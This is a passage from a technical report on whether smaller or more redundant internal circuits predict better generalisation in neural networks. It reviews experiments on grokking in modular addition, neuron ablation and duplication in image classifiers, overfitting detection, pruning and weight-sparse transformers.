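So k copies give k^(1 − κ/2) times the output of one. For four copies, this factor is 2 at κ = 1, 1 at κ = 2 and 1/2 at κ = 3. Weight decay therefore pushes towards more copies at κ = 1 and fewer at κ = 3, and has neither effect at κ = 2. The κ = 2 result matches the two-layer parity networks, where splitting a neuron into two identical ones left the penalty unchanged.

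Deeper networks should therefore avoid exact copies, yet the transformer for modular addition keeps several frequencies because together they give a larger margin. Sharing the norm equally among five frequencies weakens each by a factor of 5^(κ/2), but combining them multiplies the margin by 2.41/0.0015, or about 1,560. Five are therefore better than one until κ exceeds about 9. A number passes through six weight matrices in the transformer's embedding, attention, MLP and output. If κ were 6, five frequencies would give about 12 times the margin of one. Dropping frequency 14 and keeping the other four would give about 15 times the margin of one, so the best number of frequencies would be a handful, as in the trained networks.

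This estimate treats the frequencies as sharing no weights, although they share the embedding and some attention heads. It also ignores the connections that bypass layers. It illustrates how one training penalty can remove identical copies yet preserve parallel pathways whose errors differ.

### Collecting the easiest circuits

The efficiency theory describes where training should end, but a network might instead end up with a solution that is easier to reach. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a written discussion, Kaarel and Dmitry consider how the order of learning affects the result. Dmitry agrees that competition between circuits is largely the right account of modular addition. He and Nina Rimsky have also developed the idea of a low-hanging-fruit prior, a tendency for networks to learn the easiest available circuits one after another.

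Suppose one solution consists of two circuits that each need 10 correct parameters, and each circuit reduces the error on its own. Another solution needs only 15 correct parameters, but doesn't reduce the error until all of them are right. If finding each parameter were like guessing a coin toss, the first solution would take about 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048, attempts, and the second 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Training would then tend to find the solution with 20 parameters, although the one with 15 is simpler. Gradient descent also depends on partial progress that reduces the error, although it doesn't guess at random.

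This predicts that a network will learn several solutions to a task if they are about equally easy. Dmitry and Rimsky tested the prediction on images that each contained a handwritten digit and a small pattern, either of which indicated the correct label. The network could learn to read the digits, memorise the patterns, or do both. It learned both at similar rates, in separate modules that each provided evidence for the answer.

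They then moved the network's weights in a direction that disabled one module and preserved the other. The error on the combined images rose noticeably, but only about a tenth as much as it did for the disabled module, so the modules were not entirely redundant. For example, suppose two modules make independent errors and each favours the right one of two classes by odds of 100 to 1. Their combined odds are 10,000 to 1, so removing either module leaves the prediction the same but raises the loss about a hundredfold.

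The experiment challenges the redundancy version because the extra module did not replace a general solution or prevent the network from learning one. It also shows that a memorised pathway can coexist with a general one and produce the same output, as long as the memorised patterns recur in new images. But Dmitry and Rimsky constructed the task to have two solutions of similar difficulty, so the result does not show how often ordinary data allow two such solutions. In modular addition, they found that frequencies often formed in pairs or threes, which should be rare if training simply selected one circuit after another.

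Dmitry disputes the common claim that networks need weight decay to generalise on modular addition. In his and Rimsky's experiments, well-designed networks often generalised without it, and weight decay made the results worse in some networks with frozen layers. The learning rate and the choice of optimiser made a large difference. However, he counts any sudden generalisation as grokking, even if the network has not memorised its training data first, so his observations do not directly contradict studies of delayed generalisation. Varma and colleagues acknowledge grokking without weight decay as the biggest limitation of their theory and suggest that gradient descent itself may have an effect similar to that of weight decay.

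### The learning coefficient

To compare circuits of different kinds, Dmitry and Rimsky estimate their effective number of parameters using the learning coefficient, λ. This quantity comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which different weights can compute the same function. Roughly, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε decreases. λ is d/2 if all d parameters matter independently, and smaller if some can change without affecting the loss.

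For example, suppose two copies of a circuit contribute w₁ and w₂ to a score that should be 1, and the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The loss depends only on the sum, so the settings with a loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The learning coefficient λ is therefore 1/2, the same as for a single weight. Like description length, the learning coefficient barely changes when a circuit is copied exactly, so a low value is not evidence that a network has only one pathway.

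Effective dimension distinguishes a rule from a table. Dmitry estimates that one memorised example has an effective dimension of roughly one. A frequency needs sines and cosines for all 113 numbers, so it uses on the order of 113 parameters, but it helps with all 12,769 questions. Up to constant factors, a frequency therefore gives about 113 times as much benefit per parameter as a memorised answer.

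Ranking a network's circuits by benefit per parameter gives what Dmitry calls an efficiency spectrum. The ranking implies that the network should memorise first during training, because each memorised answer is small and easy to learn. The memorised answers should also disappear first when noise is gradually added to the trained network's weights, because they are the least efficient. Dmitry reports that his experiments with Rimsky confirmed both predictions, and that the estimated learning coefficients closely matched this simple account.

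In this picture, the number of different circuits across inputs and the number of pathways to each answer, which the hypothesis tends to merge, change in opposite directions. A network that has memorised 30% of the sums has about 3,830 small circuits, but uses only one to answer any given question. After grokking, it has perhaps five and uses all of them for every question. The number of circuits has fallen by a factor of several hundred, as the consistency version predicts, while the number of pathways to each answer has risen from one to five, the opposite of what the redundancy version predicts. Real memorisation is probably less tidy. Varma and colleagues say they do not understand the algorithm by which their networks memorise, and measure it only as whatever the cosine terms leave unexplained.

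### Complexity during grokking

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* measures the complexity of the whole network without identifying its circuits. It estimates complexity by compressing the weights as far as possible while keeping the network's behaviour about the same. In regularised networks, complexity rises as they memorise the training data and falls as they generalise. Unregularised networks remain complex and do not generalise.

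In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in a much larger model, a 48-layer transformer that learned the four arithmetic operations modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four bins with equal numbers of weights, divided the result into 4 × 4 blocks and estimated the complexity of each kind of block from how often very short programs produce it. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves them in the same bins, so it does not lower the estimate. Complexity stayed high during memorisation, which lasted until about step 1,000. It fell sharply by step 10,000, as the model began to generalise, and was lowest at the last checkpoint, step 100,000.

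Like description length, this measure adds only log₂(n) bits when a block occurs n times. The fall in complexity is therefore evidence that the weights became more regular, but not that the model has fewer pathways to each answer.

Zhang and colleagues also measured which attention heads affected the answer. During memorisation, important heads were scattered over all 48 layers. In the final model, they were concentrated in the first and last thirds, and skipping attention in the middle layers made almost no difference to accuracy. This fits the size version of the hypothesis, since the circuit came to occupy fewer layers. Zhang and colleagues call the middle layers functionally redundant, but redundancy in the hypothesis means that the layers could produce the answer themselves. The experiment shows only that the model can do without them, so they may be idle.

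To get exact numbers, Zhang and colleagues built a simpler model in which each weight connects a frequency of one input to a frequency of the other. With 97 frequencies per input, there are 97², or 9,409, possible connections. They estimate λ as half the number of connections in use. This estimate falls from about 4,705 when the model memorises to 48.5 when it generalises, because addition needs only the 97 connections that join each frequency to the same frequency in the other input.

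The size of this drop depends on the model's design, because the training objective directly penalises every connection in use. Zhang and colleagues caution that they have not shown ordinary transformers to work the same way. Simplification eliminates 9,312 connections between mismatched frequencies, but even in this model it leaves 97 matched ones in parallel rather than a single pathway.

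## Image classifiers with shuffled labels and duplicated neurons

In modular addition, researchers could distinguish the general rule from memorised answers because they knew what the rule looked like. Nobody knows what rule a network should use to recognise a cat, so experiments on image classifiers usually control how many examples the network has to memorise by shuffling some of the training labels.

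### Removing units in random order

Morcos and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on data with different fractions of the labels shuffled: a multi-layer perceptron for MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and the researchers treated each filter's output, called a feature map, as one unit.

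They then set randomly chosen units to zero, one after another, and measured accuracy as more units were removed. The resulting cumulative ablation curve starts at the accuracy of the intact network and ends at chance. The area under the curve measures how well the network keeps its accuracy as it loses units. For example, if accuracy is 100%, 95%, 90%, 60% and 10% after the removal of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the units, the area is 0.75, where 1 would mean that accuracy never fell. A network with accuracies of 100%, 60%, 30%, 15% and 10% at the same points has an area of 0.40.

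Accuracy here means training accuracy, because a network trained on fully shuffled labels is no better than chance on new images even when intact. On all three datasets, networks trained on shuffled labels broke after fewer removals than networks trained on true labels, although the curves did not always follow the exact share of shuffled labels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the shuffled-label networks were also more sensitive when the researchers added random noise to every unit without removing any. Setting units to their average lowered accuracy more than setting them to zero, so the height of a curve depends on the type of ablation.

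Fitting shuffled labels is harder than fitting true ones, and that alone might make a network fragile. Morcos and colleagues therefore also trained 200 networks of identical design on unmodified CIFAR-10. These differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five networks that generalised best withstood more ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have a lower generalisation error. The networks fell into two clusters, one robust and one fragile, but the same trend appeared within clusters.

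The area also predicted test accuracy. In another 192 networks, covering 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step), its rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.914. The researchers repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations and picked the one with the largest area. The pick was the best of the 48 in 13% of draws, among the best five in 83%, and among the best ten in 98%. Random picks would give about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was one percentage point below the best available. When the researchers tracked a digit classifier through training, the area began to fall when the test loss began to diverge from the training loss.

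These are strong results for 2018, but the comparison does not hold learning rate and batch size fixed, and either could have affected robustness and generalisation separately. The same problem later arose when sharpness was used to predict generalisation, and Morcos and colleagues considered their findings consistent with the related idea that flat solutions generalise better. In Sager and colleagues' 2026 parity experiment, the networks that withstood random deletion better did not generalise better.

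### More units in use, fewer to spare

Circuit size and redundancy both affect the curves, so the curves cannot confirm Morcos and colleagues' explanation that memorising networks are fragile because they use more of their units.

Suppose a prediction needs all s units of a circuit, and the experimenter removes each unit with probability p. The circuit survives with probability (1 − p)^s. If the network has r separate copies of the circuit, the prediction survives as long as one copy does, which has probability

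1 − (1 − (1 − p)^s)^r

With a fifth of the units removed, this gives:

| Units per circuit | Separate copies | Chance that the prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 1 | 11% |

Under ablation, one unit without a copy does about as well as three copies of a four-unit circuit, so a high ablation curve could come from small circuits or from redundancy. The formula depends on how many units each prediction needs and how many alternatives it has, not on the total number of units in use.

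A memorising network can therefore use more units than a generalising one and still have fewer to spare. For example, two networks might have 100 units each. The memorising one uses all 100, in 25 circuits of four units, each responsible for its own share of the training images. The generalising one uses only 20, in five copies of a single four-unit circuit that handles every image. Removing a fifth of each network's units leaves the memorising network with 41% of its predictions on average, and the generalising one with 93%.

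This example fits the size version of the hypothesis, if that version is about the whole task, because the memorising network has the larger active part. It contradicts the redundancy version, because the generalising network has the spare pathways. It also fits the consistency version, since the generalising network applies the same circuits to every image.

The real classifiers behaved like the two imaginary ones, which counts against the redundancy version. But smaller margins could also explain the result, as memorised predictions may have them. If the right class leads by less, the same damage changes more predictions, even if both networks have equally many pathways. Training with dropout can also force a memorising network to keep spare copies.

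Looking for units that respond to one class would not help to count the pathways. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity as (m − r)/(m + r), where m is a unit's mean activity for the class that activates it most and r is its mean activity for all other classes. A unit with a mean activity of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. In the digit classifier, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage from removing the unit. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although this pattern came mostly from the early layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective.

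### Copies of the same features in wide networks

An ablation curve shows that a network can do without some units, but not whether the remaining units carry the same information as the lost ones. Doimo and colleagues examined this in the last hidden layer of wide classifiers. They kept a random subset of the layer's neurons, set the rest to zero and measured the test error without retraining. They tested 500 random subsets of each size.

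They compared each error with that of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks, which served as an estimate of the best achievable error. Let w be the number of neurons in the subset. Once w passed a critical size, the excess over the ensemble's error followed

excess error ∝ 1/√w

Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore halved the excess. Below the critical size, the error fell faster because each additional neuron still added new information.

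Averaging independent noise would be expected to produce this square root. Two further checks support this interpretation. Subsets above the critical size fitted almost all the training data on their own. A linear formula also reconstructed the whole layer's activations from such a subset almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were practically uncorrelated. Doimo and colleagues call these subsets clones.

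The critical size was about 50 of the layer's 512 neurons for a network that classified digits as odd or even, 64 to 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10, and 128 to 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The digit network's layer could therefore hold about ten separate clones, and the others five to eight. The layer has no fixed division into clones, because almost any random subset of the critical size is enough. The number of sufficient subsets is therefore extremely large, although only a handful can exist without sharing neurons.

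Even these are not fully separate pathways, because they all receive input from the same earlier layers. The width of those layers also matters. When the researchers widened a whole network but kept a 128-neuron layer at the end, 16 random neurons from that layer were enough to fit the training data. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network left its test error about the same.

Clones appeared only when training included weight decay and continued until the training error reached zero. In one CIFAR-10 network, the full layer reached zero training error at about epoch 160. Over the next 20 epochs, random subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached it, while the test error fell slightly and then levelled off. Most of the drop in test error had come earlier. An identical network trained without weight decay developed no clones, and the errors of the linear reconstruction remained correlated.

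Weight decay was associated with fewer active neurons in the sparse parity network and more duplicated neurons in the image classifier. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tests, is that weight decay reduces the number of distinct features in both networks. The surplus neurons would then become inactive in the parity network and duplicate other neurons in the image classifier.

Duplication is most pronounced in networks that generalise well, which suggests that it is not a sign of memorisation. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy in one family of networks rose from 84.1% in the narrowest to 96.1% in the widest. But this does not show that the copies caused the improvement, because the wider networks also had wider earlier layers and could learn more features.

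On ImageNet, Doimo and colleagues found no clones even when the last layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the standard width. A random half of that layer was not enough to reconstruct the rest, and training error was still about 8%. The wider network nevertheless generalised better, with a test accuracy of 79.5% compared with 77.6% at the standard width. Width can therefore improve generalisation without producing duplicates, at least while the network still has features to learn.

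### Prunable units and duplicate units

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prunable units, which a network can lose with little change to its output, from redundant units, whose activity is a linear combination of the activity of other units in the same layer. A unit can have either property without the other. "Duplicate units" is a clearer name for redundant units.

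The difference is easy to see in a small example adapted from their constructions. Suppose a narrow network has one unit with activity u and an outgoing weight of 1, so its output is u. A wider network can produce the same output with two units in several ways:

| Activities of the two units | Outgoing weights | Is one a duplicate? | Output without the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and u | 1 and 0 | Yes | u |
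| u and v, which are unrelated | 1 and 0 | No | u |
| u and u | 10 and −9 | Yes | 10u |

In the last row, the units carry identical information, but the network needs both because their large contributions almost cancel. Ablation therefore shows no backup, although comparing the units' activations would suggest that one could replace the other.

Casper and colleagues measured prunable and duplicate units in networks from a quarter to four times the standard width. For prunable units, they estimated how many units they could remove at random while leaving 80% of the predicted labels unchanged. For duplicate units, they took the number of units in a layer and subtracted the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in its activations. In ImageNet classifiers, each doubling of the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9 and the number of duplicate units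 by 1.8 to 2.2.

They then trained CIFAR-10 networks on random labels. The number of duplicate units again more than doubled with each doubling of the width, so this growth does not imply generalisation. This weakens any claim that duplicates are a reliable sign that a network has learned a rule. However, the result concerns only how fast the number of duplicates grew, and a memorising network could still have fewer duplicates than a generalising one of the same width.

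The two studies' findings on regularisation also seem to conflict. In Casper and colleagues' experiments, weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) only modestly affected the growth in prunable and duplicate units, whereas Doimo and colleagues found no clones without weight decay. The conflict may come from the measures, because a network can have many duplicate units without having a complete spare set. If 100 neurons vary in only 60 independent directions, 40 count as duplicates. But a clone has to cover all 60 directions, so it needs at least 60 neurons, and the layer is too small for two separate clones.

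In one architecture, wide networks that started with smaller random weights gained mostly prunable units, while those that started with larger ones gained more duplicates. Test accuracy held up as the networks grew wider in both cases. Counting only one of these kinds of unit could therefore show a large difference between networks that perform about equally well.

### Looking for overfitting without a test set

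If a model's internal patterns reveal memorisation, they could replace a test set when data are scarce. In *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, Satrajit Chatterjee and Alan Mishchenko looked for parts of a model that only a few training examples activate. They converted each model into a logic circuit, a network of simple gates whose signals are all 0 or 1. "Circuit" here has its engineering meaning and refers to the whole model.

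A lookup table compares each input with every stored example. One of its signals is 1 for the first training image and 0 for all others. Chatterjee and Mishchenko call a signal's value a rare pattern if it occurs for at most l training examples. They run the training set through the model again, flipping every rare pattern to the opposite value. With l = 1, the lookup table can no longer recognise any individual image, and its training accuracy falls to chance.

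They converted three digit classifiers of the same design into logic circuits of 35 to 52 million gates and applied this test to each. The table shows how much training accuracy fell when they flipped patterns that occur for at most 64 of the 60,000 images.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Loss after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 2 epochs | 97% | 97% | 1.4% |
| True labels, 100 epochs | 99.9% | 98.2% | about 20% |
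| Shuffled labels, 300 epochs | 91.3% | 9.7% | about 45% |

The loss correctly ranks the networks by the gap between training and test accuracy, but not by test accuracy itself. Of the two networks trained on true labels, the one trained for 100 epochs lost far more than the one trained for 2 epochs but was better on new digits, so someone who used the test to choose between them would have picked the worse one. As in the parity example with 50 wrong labels, a network can memorise a few examples without harming its general rule.

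Counting rare patterns did not work. In the shuffled-label network, about 90% of the training images triggered no pattern unique to that image, slightly more than in the network trained for 100 epochs on true labels. A rare pattern may also have no effect on the output, so the test flips patterns instead of counting them. Chatterjee and Mishchenko conclude that even networks trained on random labels learn patterns that several examples share. These networks therefore do not memorise each example with its own circuit, and the earlier illustration with 25 separate circuits is a simplification.

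Another experiment better supports the consistency version. Half the labels in the training set were random, so a network that had learned only the correctly labelled examples would score about 50% to 55%. As the researchers flipped increasingly common patterns, the accuracy of eight networks with different amounts of training converged to about 50%. The outputs that stopped matching their training labels first were for examples the networks had learned late, which were mostly mislabelled. Within a single network, memorised examples therefore seem to depend more on rarely used parts than examples that follow the general pattern do.

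The test also depends on how the model is built, even when the function stays the same. Suppose the output should equal a, whatever the values of b and c. A model can pass a straight through, or it can check separately for each of the four combinations of b and c:

(a and b and c) or (a and not b and c) or (a and b and not c) or (a and not b and not c)

Both versions are correct on all eight possible inputs. But each of the four checks is true for only one input, so flipping rare patterns disables them all and the output is always 0. The direct version is unaffected. The test therefore flags a model as overfitted for dividing a rule among special cases, even though the model generalises perfectly.

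Redundancy can also hide overfitting. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were about 1,000 times more tolerant of random bit flips than the neural networks, probably because the trees are redundant. When the researchers flipped only rare patterns, a forest trained on random labels still lost accuracy more slowly than the digit network trained for 2 epochs. They warn that someone could hide overfitting from noise-based tests by adding redundancy to a model. The warning also applies to Morcos and colleagues' measure, which is based on how much random damage a model tolerates.

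*Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022) uses unlabelled examples and two measures of how varied the neurons' activity is. Entropy measures how much one neuron's activity varies across inputs. Mutual information measures how much one neuron's activity reveals about another's, so it is high for duplicate neurons. For two neurons that are each on for half the inputs, it is 1 bit if they are always on together and 0 if they vary independently.

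As the researchers shuffled more MNIST labels, the networks' neurons became more varied (higher entropy) and less similar to one another. The same happened in DistilBERT, a small language model, with film reviews, although entropy rose clearly only once many labels were wrong. This agrees with the ablation results, since neurons that share little information are less able to replace one another.

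Networks that relied on a shortcut showed the opposite pattern. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues coloured the digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, then trained a network to tell the two groups apart, which it could do by colour alone. The more reliable the colour was in training, the less each neuron's activity varied, the more similar the neurons became to one another, and the worse the network did on digits whose colours no longer matched. The paper calls this heuristic memorisation. In this report's terms, it is a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation, because the network has learned a simple rule that holds only for the training distribution.

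One kind of failure therefore came with low redundancy and the other with high redundancy. The measures ranked the digit networks perfectly in both experiments, with a Kendall's tau of 1.0, but only because the researchers knew which direction meant worse generalisation. For film reviews, tau was between 0.6 and 0.8. On a more natural task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies, tau ranged from 0.07 to 0.60, depending on how the researchers assessed gender bias. The reported values are consistent with comparing only five or six models at a time. Bansal and colleagues caution that the measures are not directly comparable between networks of different sizes.

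### How much duplication is useful

A preprint from October 2025, *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, proposes that both too little and too much redundancy impair generalisation. It measures redundancy by the number of directions in which a layer's activations vary. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, and D is the number of neurons, then

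effective number of directions r = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

redundancy = 1 − r/D

For example, 100 neurons have a redundancy of 0.96 if their activity varies equally in 4 directions, and 0 if it varies equally in all 100.

The preprint tests this with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of images. The researchers varied a penalty on redundancy between runs and kept everything else the same. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise the CIFAR-100 classes.

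| Weight of the penalty | Redundancy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 36.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 41.4% |
| 500 | 0.19 | 39.6% |

Accuracy was highest at the middle level of redundancy. Reducing redundancy improved accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points, which is fairly large and the closest that any of these image experiments comes to supporting the redundancy version. The evidence that too little redundancy hurts accuracy is much weaker. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points between the last two rows, but two runs with the same redundancy already differed by 0.7. The penalty also increased 50,000-fold between those rows, with no runs in between to show which level is best. The preprint's theory does not settle the matter, because it assumes that performance suffers at both extremes.

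The measure records how unevenly activity is spread rather than the number of pathways. A layer can score high because many of its neurons are duplicates or because one feature has much larger activations than the rest.

This result can be consistent with Doimo and colleagues' finding that duplication accompanies better generalisation in wide classifiers. In a layer of fixed size, copies take up room that other features could use. A layer of 500 neurons can hold five copies of each of 100 features, or one copy of each of 500. Widening the layer adds room, so a network can gain copies without giving up features. If so, duplication should help or do no harm when a task needs few features, and hurt when the task needs more features than the layer can hold.

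The same consideration applies to pretrained networks, which learn features from one large dataset and are then reused for another task. The 2025 preprint describes a finding by Vedant Nanda and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied modular addition. When they removed random neurons from the middle layers of such networks, accuracy on the new task hardly fell. They called this diffuse redundancy. The remaining neurons may contain copies of the lost ones. Or the new task may need only a few of the learned features, in which case the network could lose many neurons that have no copies and still do nearly as well.

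## Pruning, sparse training and dropout

Most of the experiments so far compared networks that happened to differ in their circuits. A causal test deliberately changes the circuits and measures the effect on generalisation. Pruning and sparse training limit the connections a network can use, while dropout discourages reliance on any single unit. All three also change how the network trains, which can affect test error regardless of the number of pathways.

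### Why pruning can lower test error

Researchers who prune a trained network to improve it, unlike those who prune to measure its circuit, train it again afterwards. In iterative magnitude pruning, they train a network, permanently set the smallest weights to zero, train the remaining weights again, and repeat. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) note in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* that this can often remove 80% to 90% of the weights without raising test error, and that moderate pruning often lowers it. It is not obvious why removing weights should help, since larger networks often generalise better than smaller ones. The traditional explanation, that a network with fewer weights is less able to overfit, doesn't account for the better generalisation of larger networks.

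In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) pruned two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, removing 42% of VGG11's parameters and 46% of ResNet18's. They kept the number of removed filters the same but varied whether they removed those with the smallest weights, those with the largest weights or a random selection. They measured stability as the share of accuracy that survives a pruning step, so a fall from 80% to 60% accuracy is a stability of 0.75.

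Less stable pruning led to higher final test accuracy. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Removing the largest filters did the most immediate damage, yet it could produce higher final accuracy than removing the smallest. Very disruptive pruning stopped helping. When pruning removed 59% of ResNet18's parameters instead of 46%, targeting the largest filters no longer gave higher accuracy than targeting the smallest.

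The removal did not have to be permanent either. Bartoldson and colleagues set filters to zero for 50 training batches and then let them train again, and final accuracy was about the same as after permanent pruning. Adding random noise to the weights also helped if it lasted long enough. They conclude that pruning works like noise, since the remaining filters must learn to work without the missing ones. They did not count circuits, so the restored filters may have formed new pathways.

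Jin and colleagues studied another side effect of pruning, the extra training. Their procedure removed a fifth of the remaining weights in each round, so a network with 1% of its weights left had gone through about 20 additional rounds of training. They gave dense networks the same additional training without pruning them. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the dense network generalised as well as the pruned one at every pruned size down to about 1% of the original weights.

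On clean data, the best pruned networks also fitted the training examples at least as well as the original dense networks. If pruning helped by preventing memorisation, one would expect them to fit those examples less well.

The result changed when the researchers gave some training images wrong labels. Compared with ordinary dense training, the best pruning lowered VGG-16's test error by 5.2 percentage points with 15% wrong labels, 16.1 with 30% and 34.6 with 60%. Extra training alone often could not match this. Jin and colleagues also trained narrower networks for the normal length of time, which reduces size without adding training:

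| Method | Extra training | Fewer weights | Compared with pruning, clean labels | Compared with pruning, some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer dense training | Yes | No | As good or better | Worse in 9 of 13 tests |
| Narrower network | No | Yes | Worse in 4 of 5 tests | At most 2.1 points worse |

The extra training that comes with pruning therefore accounts for the improvement when labels are clean. When some labels are wrong, having fewer weights also helps, because the network fits the wrong labels less closely. In the dense VGG-16, the training loss was 0.03 to 0.13 higher on wrongly labelled examples than on the others, compared with 1.38 to 2.97 higher in the best pruned versions.

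The second benefit is the best causal support that pruning offers for the size version of the hypothesis, but it concerns the size of the whole network. Jin and colleagues did not measure the size of the network's circuits or the number of pathways to each prediction.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Sparse training restricts a network's connections while it learns. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

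They then searched for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar small units) that reached a fixed level of performance, with all other nodes held at their average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well.

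The two models performed almost equally well despite a 16-fold difference in circuit size. This counts against circuit size as a general predictor, although the researchers chose them because their performance matched. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

Part of the 16-fold difference comes from how circuit size is measured. The search removes nodes, but circuit size is the number of nonzero weights between the nodes that remain. A dense model has 100 edges between ten channels and ten neurons, while a sparse model might have only ten. The dense circuit can therefore look much larger even when it has the same number of nodes.

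Gao and colleagues also changed the training in other ways, and the relation between circuit size and performance depended on what they changed:

| Change | Prediction of Python code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

Varying only the total number of weights would suggest that smaller circuits go with better performance, while varying only the sparsity or the amount of text would suggest the opposite. Circuit size could still have a causal effect on generalisation if each change also affected performance in other ways, but circuit size alone could not be used to tell which model was better.

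The sparse models had little effective backup for these tasks. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on its task became much worse. Sparse training discourages duplication more directly than weight decay does, because every duplicate connection uses up part of a fixed allowance of nonzero weights, but it did not remove all duplication. In one model, an attention layer estimated how deeply a list was nested, and the next layer added nearly the same estimate again, partly by repeating the computation and partly by copying the result. Replacing the second estimate with a rescaled version of the first raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for deleting it.

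The circuit that uses this estimate is small but generalises badly outside the training distribution. It decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. In a context of 10 tokens (the units of text a model reads), a flat list with one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But in a context of 40 tokens, the nested list gives 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit treats the list as flat.

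Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model, which closed long nested lists with too few brackets. They could also make the model add a bracket to a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. The whole circuit had only seven nodes and four edges after some simplification by hand. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so their larger circuits did not prevent it.

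The small circuit did give researchers an explanation they could use to predict the failure. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even individual weights in weight-sparse models often have a meaning researchers can identify, unlike weights in dense models. This makes sparse models easier to check, whether or not they generalise better.

### Training for separate modules

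Another way to get smaller circuits is to divide the network into groups of neurons and penalise interaction between the groups. Golechha and colleagues call this penalty an enmeshment loss in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (2024). With it, the groups learned smaller, disjoint circuits for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha and colleagues present the approach as a way to make networks learn simpler functions.

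Separate circuits for "cat" and "truck" are not redundant, because they lead to different predictions. The penalty could shrink each circuit without changing how many pathways lead to "cat". Earlier work suggests that it may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes training methods that made multi-layer perceptrons easier to divide into groups, with little loss of accuracy. But if the hypothesis is right, a simpler internal structure should have improved accuracy on new inputs, so even a small loss is disappointing.

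Pruning can produce some of this structure without a special penalty. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that pruned networks were often easier to divide into groups than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions, although the groups were far from cleanly separated.

### Pruned circuits that seem to beat the full network

The pruning experiments above retrained the remaining weights. If a circuit generalised better than the full network without retraining, extra training could not be the reason. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) reported what looks like such a result in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*. They extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 categories in AlexNet, an early image classifier. As they removed connections, their performance measure at first rose. For the median category, it peaked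 at 188% of the full network's value, with 13.3% of the connections left.

The measure is called circuit substitution accuracy. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, explain how it works. The researchers score each connection by its estimated effect on one category's output unit and remove the lowest-scoring connections. They put the pruned circuit's output for that category back into the full network, which still supplies the other 999 outputs. The measure is then

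share of the category's images recognised − share of other images wrongly assigned to the category

They also adjust the output unit's bias to make this difference as large as possible. This corrects for overall shifts in activation caused by pruning, but it can also inflate the result.

Suppose there are 20 images of each category, and the full network recognises 10 of the 20 dogs and mistakes 10 of the 19,980 other images for dogs. The measure is then about 50%. Raising the bias makes the network answer "dog" more often. If it now recognises 19 dogs and mistakes 400 other images for dogs, the measure rises to 93%, or 186% of its earlier value. But the share of "dog" answers that are correct falls from half to less than 5%.

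A fair comparison therefore needs the same adjustment in the full network, and neither abstract mentions one. Without it, the bias could account for some or all of the increase. Even a real increase would mean only that the circuit is better at detecting one category, not that a pruned network is better at choosing among all 1,000.

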